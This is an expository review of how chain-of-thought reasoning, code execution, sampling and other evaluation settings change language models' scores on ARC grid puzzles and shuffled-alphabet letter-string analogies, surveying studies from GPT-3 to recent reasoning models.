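# How step-by-step reasoning, code execution and other test settings change language models' scores on abstraction benchmarks

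## What abstraction benchmarks ask and what counts as eliciting an ability

An abstraction benchmark is a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test from the 1930s, uses this format. AI researchers adopted it because a puzzle with a new rule is hard to solve from memory. They now use it mainly to test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that AI companies routinely quote scores on these benchmarks when they present a new model. But a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The same model may fail a puzzle when it has to answer at once and solve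 it when it can first reason in writing or run a program.

### Grid puzzles and letter strings

The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A miniature task in the same style, with dots for black cells and letters for green, magenta and yellow ones, looks like this:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

. G .     . . G      . . .     . . .      . . . .
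. G .  →  . . G      M . .  →  . . M      Y Y . .  →  ?
. . .     . . .      M . .     . . M      . Y . .
```

The rule is that the coloured shape slides to the right until it touches the edge. In the answer, the yellow shape therefore fills the last two cells of the middle row and the last cell of the bottom row. A person sees coloured squares. A language model usually receives the grid as a matrix of integers, in which each number from 0 to 9 stands for a colour. With 0 for black and 4 for yellow, the test grid becomes:

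```
0 0 0 0
4 4 0 0
0 4 0 0
```

ARC tasks have 3.3 examples on average, and their grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and fails the task if a single cell is wrong. The score is the share of tasks solved.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen before, and he designed ARC to measure it. By this definition, a chess program's skill after millions of games is not by itself evidence of intelligence. ARC therefore limits how much a solver can rely on experience and prior knowledge. Each task has its own rule, neither the solver nor its developer should know the evaluation tasks in advance, and the only knowledge required is what Chollet called core knowledge: objects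 that hold together and persist, goals, small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. He argued that the test allows a fair comparison between people and machines because people have this knowledge too.

*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (Melanie Mitchell, 2024) describes how the 1,000 tasks are now divided to keep some of them unknown: 400 are for training, 400 are for public evaluation, 100 are fully private, and 100 are "semi-private". The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run only on their owners' servers, so the tasks have to be sent to the company. The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, kept the grid format but made the rules harder, and ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small interactive games.

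Letter-string analogies are older and need no grid. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised them in the 1980s as a small, idealised domain for studying how people make analogies. For example, if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The literal answer ijke, which replaces the last letter with e, also fits the example. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that such problems have no single correct answer, although people generally agree on an answer. "Correct" here means the answer that the researchers judged to show the intended abstraction.

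The puzzles become harder when the target looks less like the source. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) combined six kinds of change with targets that double every letter, run backwards or have irrelevant letters in between. The changes include taking the next letter, removing a repeated letter and sorting the string. For example, if the change is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, the doubled target iijjkkll should become iijjkkmm.

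### Answering at once, reasoning in writing and running code

A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each token. In direct answering, the model must answer without writing any reasoning first. To complete ijkl, it has to identify which letter changed in the example, what kind of change it was and which letter comes after l, without writing anything down. A grid answer takes many tokens, and the model can use the cells it has already written, but it still needs the rule before it can place the first cells correctly.

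A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. A tester can prompt for it ("think step by step"), or the developer can train the model to do it by default. A model trained to produce a long chain of thought is called a reasoning model. When a model answers directly, it draws the answer *y* from P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the task. With a chain of thought, it first draws the steps *z* from P(*z* | *x*), which become part of its input, and then draws the answer from P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

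There is a mathematical reason why writing out steps should help. Some problems require a series of computations, each using the result of the last. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that without written steps, the network's depth limits the number of such computations, and that writing *T* steps raises the limit to *T*. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) reports that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Whether a given trained model uses the extra capacity has to be tested empirically.

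Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this on a small model they had trained to write out multiplication step by step. They overwrote single intermediate values and let the model continue. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59471 instead of 59451. It had calculated with the altered carry, much as a program uses the value stored in a variable. But in multiplications by 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the altered carry, so the answer does not always depend on a written step.

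With code execution, the model can also write a program, run it, and read the output before answering. One benefit is accuracy on tasks such as counting positions in an alphabet or copying a large grid, which are trivial for a program but error-prone for a model that writes token by token. Suppose a solver has found the right rule and gets each cell right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. It would get every cell right 91% of the time on a grid of 90 cells, about the median size in ARC, but only 41% of the time on a 30×30 grid, which has 900 cells.

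Writing a program also lets the model test a guess. In the miniature puzzle, a solver might first guess that the shape moves one column to the right. A program for this rule reproduces the first example but fails on the second. A program that mirrors the grid fails on the first but reproduces the second. A program that slides the shape to the edge reproduces both, so the solver can run it on the test grid. Finding a program that reproduces the given examples and running it on the new input is known as program synthesis. Chollet thought that researchers would do best to understand ARC as a program synthesis problem. He imagined a solver that generates many candidate programs, keeps those that fit the examples, ranks them by simplicity or likelihood, and submits the outputs of the top three. He also warned that the simplest program that fits the examples would often be the wrong one for the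 test.

### The settings a tester fixes

Chain of thought and code execution are only two of the choices behind a score. A tester who runs a language model on ARC or on letter strings settles at least the following:

| Setting | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How to word the instructions, and whether to include a worked example |
| Input format | Whether the model receives integers, letters or an image |
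| Reasoning effort | How long a reasoning model may think before it answers |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code, and with which software libraries |
| Memory | Whether earlier reasoning stays available on later turns, disappears or shrinks to a summary |
| Attempts | How many answers the model may give, and how one of them comes to count |
| Budget | The ceiling on tokens, time or money for each task |
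| Answer format | What form the answer must take, and whether a right answer in the wrong form counts |

Researchers do not choose all of these settings deliberately. Lewis and Mitchell ended one of their prompts with an opening bracket for the model to fill in and cut off every response at the closing bracket, which makes scoring easy but leaves practically no room for a chain of thought. Sometimes the company that owns the model decides. Beger and colleagues had to accept a fixed temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because two of the three companies' interfaces allowed no other value. Readers often cannot find out what the settings were. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

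The harness is the software that applies these settings. It sends the prompt, runs the model's code, stores or discards earlier turns and stops the test when the budget runs out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, distinguishes the harness that runs and grades a test from the one that lets a model use tools and act over many turns. It adds that evaluating an "agent" means measuring the model and the second kind of harness together. Both kinds of harness influence the score, so the word "harness" can cover both.

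Elicitation is the deliberate use of these settings to bring out what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and does not want to underestimate them. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a Python interpreter or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the best score it could reach with the same weights. Testers can only show that this gap is at least a certain size, because a better prompt or tool may always turn up.

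The number of attempts needs a measure of its own. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. With four tasks, A to D:

```
Attempt 1 solves A and B, attempt 2 solves B and C:  pass@1 = 50%
A, B and C each have at least one success:           pass@2 = 75%
```

Two attempts per task give a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore generated a larger number *n* of attempts per task, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed the probability that a random selection of *k* attempts contains at least one success:

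pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over all tasks,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a task with 3 correct answers in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. As Chen and colleagues remark, pass@k amounts to having an oracle pick the best of the *k* answers. ARC's rules build in such an oracle. Chollet allowed three trials per test grid, later ARC competitions two, and one correct answer is enough. A harness that draws many answers and submits the most frequent one has no oracle, and its result counts as a single attempt even though the computation behind it may be enormous.

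### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. For language models, *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly.

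The miniature puzzle shows how a score can overstate an ability. Someone looking only at the integers could use the rule "sort each row from smallest to largest", which reproduces both examples and gives the correct test answer without any notion of a shape or an edge. The rule fails on a shape of two colours, where the row 7 3 0 0 should become 0 0 7 3 but sorting gives 0 0 3 7. Beger and colleagues documented a real case on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in ARC's format. The task was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 stated a rule of sorting the least frequent values and returning the second smallest, which happened to produce the correct grid. Exact-match scoring gives full marks for this. One remedy is to test the same rule on several closely related inputs, as *PotARCin* (2026), an evaluation built on ARC-AGI-1, does.

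A score can understate a model's ability, and Millière and Rathkopf cite work on grammar by Hu and Frank as an example. A tester can show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, 1 or 2, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. The explicit question also requires the model to judge sentences in a prescribed format, and a model that knows the grammar can still fail at that. Millière and Rathkopf call this extra requirement an auxiliary task demand. They treat a ban on written reasoning as a related obstacle, a bottleneck on computation, and compare it to making a student do a maths problem in their head when they could solve it immediately with pen and paper.

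They also complain that AI researchers use the distinction mostly to question good scores and seldom to question bad ones. The complaint is fair, but if any failure can be blamed on an auxiliary demand, no result counts against competence. It therefore matters which demands are auxiliary. Counting letters could be part of solving a letter-string analogy or a distraction from it. A large computation budget could be an aid like pen and paper, or a way around the efficiency that Chollet set out to measure. Mitchell leans towards the stricter reading of ARC, on which a solver should need neither extensive training on the domain nor a great deal of computation per task.

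### Three questions behind one score

Part of the disagreement arises because people use one score to answer several questions. One question is how the bare model performs, with a plain prompt, one attempt and no tools. The answer is useful for comparing models or studying what they learned in training. But what counts as "bare" is a convention, since turning off a reasoning model's chain of thought removes something its developer trained it to use.

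A safety tester or a customer is more likely to ask what the model can do with help. Their tests should include code execution and generous budgets, because real users have them. A high score under these conditions shows that the model and harness can do the job together, but not which of the two is responsible. Low scores from tests without such help are weak evidence about what the model can do with it.

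Comparing the model with people is a separate question, and giving the model more help does not answer it, because the comparison requires similar conditions for both. In these studies, people typically see coloured grids while the model reads integers, and they often get instructions and a practice item while the model gets a bare prompt. The human baseline also depends on who took the test. Chollet further asked that both sides share the same range of tasks and similar prior knowledge, and that the comparison measure how much experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. The percentage of tasks solved, with or without Python, does not measure how much experience was needed.

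## Letter-string analogies with and without code execution

The dispute over letter-string analogies began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for which Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave the same puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', which would mean, for example, 64% correct where the students got 50%. Most of this lead came from the simplest puzzles, in which the target differs from the source only in its letters. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, one that arose from learning to predict text, without training on such puzzles.

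### Shuffled alphabets and invented symbols

Language models have seen the alphabet in its usual order many times, and letter-string puzzles also appear on the web. GPT-3 might therefore have continued familiar sequences without working out the rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed checking for this with counterfactual tasks, which require the same reasoning as the original task but change its usual conditions. A model with a general method should do about as well on both versions, so a drop in score on the counterfactual one suggests that the model relies on the familiar conditions.

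In *Response*, a commentary first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) applied this idea to letter strings. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order above each puzzle, and made the steps two letters long instead of one. GPT-3 then solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six categories: extending a sequence, taking a later letter, taking an earlier letter, and repairing a sequence that contains a wrong letter. Its scores did not drop much on removing a repeated letter or on sorting, where the target already contains every letter of the answer. The 121 University of Washington students tested did about as well as on the original puzzles. Hodel and West took this as a sign that GPT-3's earlier success came from its training data. But the results also fit a narrower explanation, that GPT-3 had trouble finding new letters in the shuffled alphabet, since only the four categories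 with low scores required this.

Lewis and Mitchell ran a more systematic version, first in a short paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), and then in the longer study already mentioned. For the longer study, they recruited 263 people online and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and on "alphabets" made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, across all alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most steeply on symbols. This difference shrank on harder puzzles because everyone did badly. When the target differed from the source in three further ways, such as running backwards or doubling its letters, people got 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%. The evidence that people are more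 robust than these models therefore comes mainly from the easy puzzles.

Children held up as well. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four models. Everyone solved puzzles of the same form in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols:

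| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models scored lower with the unfamiliar alphabets than with the familiar one, but the children did not. However, Stevenson and colleagues capped each model's response at ten tokens, which ruled out a chain of thought. Lewis and Mitchell also required models to answer directly.

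### A shuffled puzzle worked by hand

Hodel and West's alphabet runs xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. In this alphabet, if qahv becomes qahm, what does kwbf become? Two stretches of the list are enough to solve it:

```
position   4  5  6  7  8  9   ...   13 14 15 16 17 18
letter     k  w  b  f  z  t   ...   q  a  h  v  g  m
```

The first three letters stay the same and v changes to m. In the shuffled list, m is two places after v, so the rule is to move the last letter forward two places. Two places after f is t, so the answer is kwbt. The ordinary alphabet doesn't work here because m is nine places before v, and no letter is nine places before f.

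The solver has to consult the list twice, once to find how far m is from v and once to find the letter at the same distance from f. The step between these lookups, which everyone would call analogy, is seeing the change as a move along the list and applying that move to a different string.

### GPT-4 with code execution

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the critics had tested counting as well as analogy. Language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list, so a model could find the right rule and still give the wrong letter. To test this, they gave Hodel and West's puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python. The prompt did not mention positions or tell the model to use code.

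On the puzzle above, GPT-4 first wrote a script to look up the letters of the two source strings. It read the output, stated the rule in words, and wrote a second script to apply it. In condensed form, the code did this:

```
alphabet = list("xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse")

[alphabet.index(c) for c in "qahv"]    # 12, 13, 14, 15
[alphabet.index(c) for c in "qahm"]    # 12, 13, 14, 17

alphabet[alphabet.index("f") + 2]      # t
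```

Python counts from 0, so v is at position 15 here rather than 16. GPT-4 worked out the rule in its written reasoning, not in code, once it had the positions 15 and 17. It did not search through candidate programs as Chollet imagined for ARC, since it wrote no rival rules and did not check its rule by running it on the source. The second script also moved two places along the list and assembled the answer, so the code did somewhat more than convert letters into positions, which is the only use Webb and colleagues acknowledge.

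With code, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from people (P = 0.496). Without code it did far worse than they did. The human scores came from 99 online participants on puzzles with one-letter steps and another 97 on puzzles with two-letter steps. Webb and colleagues had to mark the code version's long responses by hand, so they gave it only ten puzzles of each kind. The errors they list imply these scores:

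| Change to the string | Correct, one-letter steps | Correct, two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| Take a later letter | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Take an earlier letter | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Extend the sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sort | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Repair the sequence | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

The overall score is 58%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A sample of this size could easily miss a real difference between the model and people, so P = 0.496 does not show that they performed equally well.

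In nine of the ten puzzles about extending a sequence with a two-letter step, GPT-4 treated the step as one letter without using code to measure it, and answered incorrectly. In the tenth, it measured the step with code and answered correctly. The sample is small, but this is the pattern we would expect if GPT-4 had difficulty finding distances in the list.

GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that required repairing a sequence, and code execution did not help. In 16 of them, its answer followed from another rule that also fits the example. Lewis and Mitchell give a case of this ambiguity from their own participants. If bfghi becomes efghi, the intended answer for hirkl is hijkl, because r is out of place. But someone who reads the change as "replace the first letter with e" will answer eirkl. Low scores in this category may therefore reflect a preference for a different rule as much as an inability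 to find any rule.

### Separating code from written reasoning

The two versions of GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment differed in more than access to Python. The prompt for the version without code asked for only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did. The version with code also ran at a higher temperature, and when it did not give a definite answer, Webb and colleagues generated new responses until it did. Its higher score could have come partly from the written reasoning.

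Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) addressed this in the published version of the paper, which has the same title, by adding a condition in which GPT-4 could reason in writing but not run code. GPT-4 did better than when it answered directly (P = 0.004), but still clearly worse than people and worse than it did with code. They also told the version with code execution not to use it. That version then scored 22.5%, practically the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%, so nothing else in OpenAI's set-up for it explains the gain. GPT-4 therefore did worst when answering directly, better with chain of thought, and best with code, where it was about level with people (P = 0.92 for the difference in this version of the paper).

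Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 might have seen the puzzles before, since its training data ran to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their puzzles. GPT-4 with code did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older version of GPT-4, trained on data up to April 2023, did about as badly as the newer one.

### What the comprehension checks rule out

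Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of the counting explanation. Following Wu and colleagues, they ran comprehension checks, which are simple questions that test whether a model can handle the altered conditions. They showed the model an unfamiliar alphabet and asked which letter comes after a given one (its successor) or before it (its predecessor). GPT-4 always named the successor correctly, and it named the predecessor correctly 97% of the time with reordered letters and 100% of the time with symbols. The weaker models made more mistakes. With reordered letters, GPT-3 got 82% of successors right and GPT-3.5 got 75% of predecessors right.

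These results rule out that GPT-4 ignored the new alphabet or did not know what "next" means in it, but they do not show that it could do the lookups inside a puzzle. The checks ask only for a neighbour of a named letter, which a model can answer by finding that letter in the prompt and copying the one beside it. In the worked puzzle, the solver instead sees v and m and has to work out how far apart they are. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-4 on this, with distances of up to two places in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time, despite its perfect score on naming neighbours. Someone who knew the range and guessed would have done better, so the wording of the question may also have confused GPT-4.

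Stevenson and colleagues used a harder check that also asked for the letter two places before or after. The results explained some of the failures, since all the models did worse at two places than at one, and Llama did badly on symbols in both the check and the puzzles. But Claude 3.5 answered the check questions about equally well in all three alphabets, so they did not explain why its puzzle score fell from 68% in Latin to 46% with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues suspect that models apply the abstract idea of an alphabet, as an ordered sequence, to an unfamiliar list less flexibly than people do. Another possibility is that Claude 3.5 could manage one lookup when a question spelled it out, but failed when it had to infer which lookups to make and chain them together within ten tokens.

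### Whether the lookup belongs to the test

Webb and colleagues regard the lookup as an auxiliary task demand, as defined in the previous section. They argue that cognition consists of separate processes that develop together in people but need not in machines, so a test of analogy should not fail a model for being bad at counting. They concede that people don't solve these puzzles by writing code to count, but they give more weight to the fact that GPT-4 was given only the shuffled puzzle, turned letters into numbers without being told to, and usually explained its correct answers accurately.

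Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that solving the puzzles requires knowing that v is the 16th letter. They argue that a solver only needs to understand what it means to come before or after something in the given alphabet, which is what the altered puzzles are meant to test. They add that the letter-string domain was never meant to involve arithmetic, since Hofstadter and Mitchell had explicitly excluded facts such as one letter being eleven places after another.

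They are right that the puzzle does not require numbered positions, since a person can solve it by putting a finger on v and moving two letters to the right. This weakens the claim as Webb and colleagues worded it, but the person still has to find v, see how far away m is, and repeat the move from f. A weaker version of the counting explanation therefore holds. The puzzles require the solver to move accurately through an unfamiliar list, and GPT-4 could not do that reliably without executing code.

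A related objection is that code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, in which the change from 15 to 17 is easy to recognize. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve problems by recasting them in familiar terms, which psychologists call re-representation. The reply has some force, because GPT-4 chose the new representation itself. But *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* recommended letter strings precisely because they test re-representation. If turning letters into positions is re-representation, Python did part of what the puzzles were meant to test.

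GPT-4's score of 21.7% understated its ability to find the rule, because the same model found the rule far more often once it could look up positions. The experiment leaves open whether GPT-4 could have worked with an unfamiliar ordering on its own. A numbered alphabet in the prompt, with no code, would be a cleaner test, since it would give the model the positions but nothing else.

### Why side demands matter more for weaker models

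Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied such side demands in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. They borrowed the concept from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. They distinguish such demands from plain difficulty. For example, larger numbers make arithmetic itself harder, while a word problem also requires reading.

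One of their tests used the digit matrices from the original GPT-3 study, which are text versions of Raven's puzzles. The model either had to write the missing digits itself, or Hu and Frank compared the probabilities it assigned to a list of possible answers. The second method demands less, and they measured the difference as a "demand gap":

demand gap = log odds of success when choosing − log odds of success when writing

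The gap shrank as models grew (P = 0.009 for the interaction between size and method). It also shrank in tests of grammar and word prediction, but not significantly in a test of trick questions. The Pythia models showed little change with size on the matrices. When Hu and Frank followed a single model through its training, its ability appeared earlier with the easier method.

Part of the gap on the matrices may be an artefact of guessing. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it by chance, so the weakest models would show a gap even if they had no hidden ability. Guessing cannot explain the results on grammar, where both methods offered two options.

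Hu and Frank did not test letter strings, code or chain of thought, so their study supports Webb and colleagues only by analogy. It gives a reason to distrust failures by weaker models, but it cannot show whether a shuffled alphabet is more like larger numbers or more like a word problem. That depends on what the puzzle is supposed to measure, which is the point in dispute. The study does suggest that if the lookup is a side demand, stronger models should be able to do it without code.

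### Reasoning models on the shuffled alphabet

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet benchmark, with 600 puzzles for each step size. They varied reasoning effort for GPT-5.4 and left the other models at their providers' default settings. They do not describe a code tool.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
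|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Webb and colleagues' participants had solved 51.5% of the puzzles with two-letter steps, so four of the five models beat them. The earlier finding that language models fail on shuffled alphabets while people cope therefore no longer holds in general. Reducing only the reasoning effort from high to low cut GPT-5.4's score on one-letter steps by about ten points, to 89.3%. But longer thinking did not always lead to higher scores. GLM-5.3 had the lowest score, although it averaged 64 seconds per puzzle, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 at high effort.

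Long and colleagues did not give the models equal computing budgets, so the ranking is weaker evidence of their ability than it seems. The models again did poorly at repairing a sequence. On two-letter steps, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so the answers marked wrong may include some that follow from another valid rule, as most of GPT-4's did.

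It is also doubtful that this task is still counterfactual. All the puzzles use one shuffled alphabet, and the alphabet and puzzles from the original dispute have been public since 2023, so the training data of later models may include them. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score is good evidence that it can solve these puzzles without Python, but a similar score on freshly shuffled alphabets would be better evidence of a general ability.

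Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, consider it an open question whether models failed earlier puzzles because of the analogies or because of other demands in the tasks. They designed puzzles that don't depend on alphabetical order. If dog goes with X, puppy with x and cat with Y, then kitten should go with y. The best models matched people in several conditions. But reordering the examples or adding an irrelevant one, such as a pillow among geometric shapes, affected the models more than the people, and difficulty counting positions in a list cannot explain that difference.

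## Step-by-step reasoning on ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose steeply once developers trained models to reason at length. In September 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 5% of the semi-private tasks. In December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Asking a model without this training to reason step by step had no such effect, and in the largest study of such prompting on this kind of task, it usually lowered scores.

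### From GPT-4o to o3-preview

GPT-4o's 5% comes from *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, gave the same plain prompt to several ordinary models and to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the semi-private set, o1-preview scored 18% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, scored 14%. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, both scored about 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with 0.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that point, trained reasoning seemed to add little on ARC beyond what a better ordinary model could achieve.

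Three months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a much larger jump. At OpenAI's direction, the foundation ran o3-preview with 6 samples per task and then with 1,024. Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, takes a sample to be a separate run on the same prompt, with the most frequent answer winning. The results on the semi-private set were:

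| Samples per task | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Both rows work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation paid for more attempts of the same length.

Voting can help a great deal even with six attempts. Suppose a model produces the right grid in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong grids all differ. The right grid then wins the vote whenever at least two of the six attempts produce it, which happens 77% of the time. With 1,024 attempts, it would practically always win. But if one wrong grid appears in half of the attempts, more attempts make that grid more likely to win.

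The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. Soon after the announcement, Mitchell put the cost of the six-sample run at $20 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the successor benchmark, gave $200 per task for that run and $20,000 for the larger one. The $26 in the table is a December 2025 revision based on the price of a later model, o3-pro. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

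OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. This is a legitimate use of those tasks, but no one has disclosed similar training for GPT-4o or o1-preview. When ARC Prize published the results, it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had contributed to the score.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists three other changes: the released model accepted images, had less computation available at test time, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.

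Its semi-private scores rose with reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 41% |
| Medium | 53% |
| High | 60.8% |

At medium effort, o3 returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. High effort at first gave no usable score, because o3 returned only 37 answers, mostly for the easier tasks, which it finished sooner. Of those answers, 82% were correct, but marking the missing ones wrong would have produced a score of about 30%. High effort could therefore have looked far better or far worse than medium effort, depending on how the missing answers were counted.

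The test harness caused at least part of the problem. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published in mid-2025, explains that the harness's connection kept timing out when models reasoned for long. It also gives the complete high-effort result, 60.8% at $0.50 per task. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 59.3% at eight times the cost per task.

The released o3 scored well below the preview's 75.7%. The model, its computation and its training had all changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

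### Prompting a model to reason and training it to reason

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solved more maths word problems when the examples in the prompt included worked solutions. This technique is called chain-of-thought prompting, and people soon got similar results by just asking models to work step by step. Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas developers typically train reasoning models through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. A reasoning model will often propose a rule, try it on the puzzle's examples and abandon it if it fails, without being asked.

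Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested how prompting a model to reason affects its ability to infer a rule from examples. They tested 16 ordinary models on nine datasets, including ARC and MiniARC, a set of similar puzzles on small grids. They compared a prompt that asked for the answer without any explanation with one that told the model to reason first. Direct answers scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average. The relative loss from reasoning was greatest on grids and other symbolic puzzles. More elaborate prompts, such as one that had the model imagine three experts discussing the problem, scored even lower.

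| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, prompted to reason | MiniARC, direct | MiniARC, prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 10.4% | 22.2% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 26.7% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.3% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Average of all models tested | 10.0% | 7.5% | 17.1% | 10.4% |

On ARC, 12 of the 14 models tested lost accuracy when they reasoned before answering. The other two, both weak, gained less than half a point. On MiniARC, all 16 models lost accuracy. GPT-4o's scores here are higher than its 5% on the semi-private set because the 835 ARC items include the public training tasks, which are easier.

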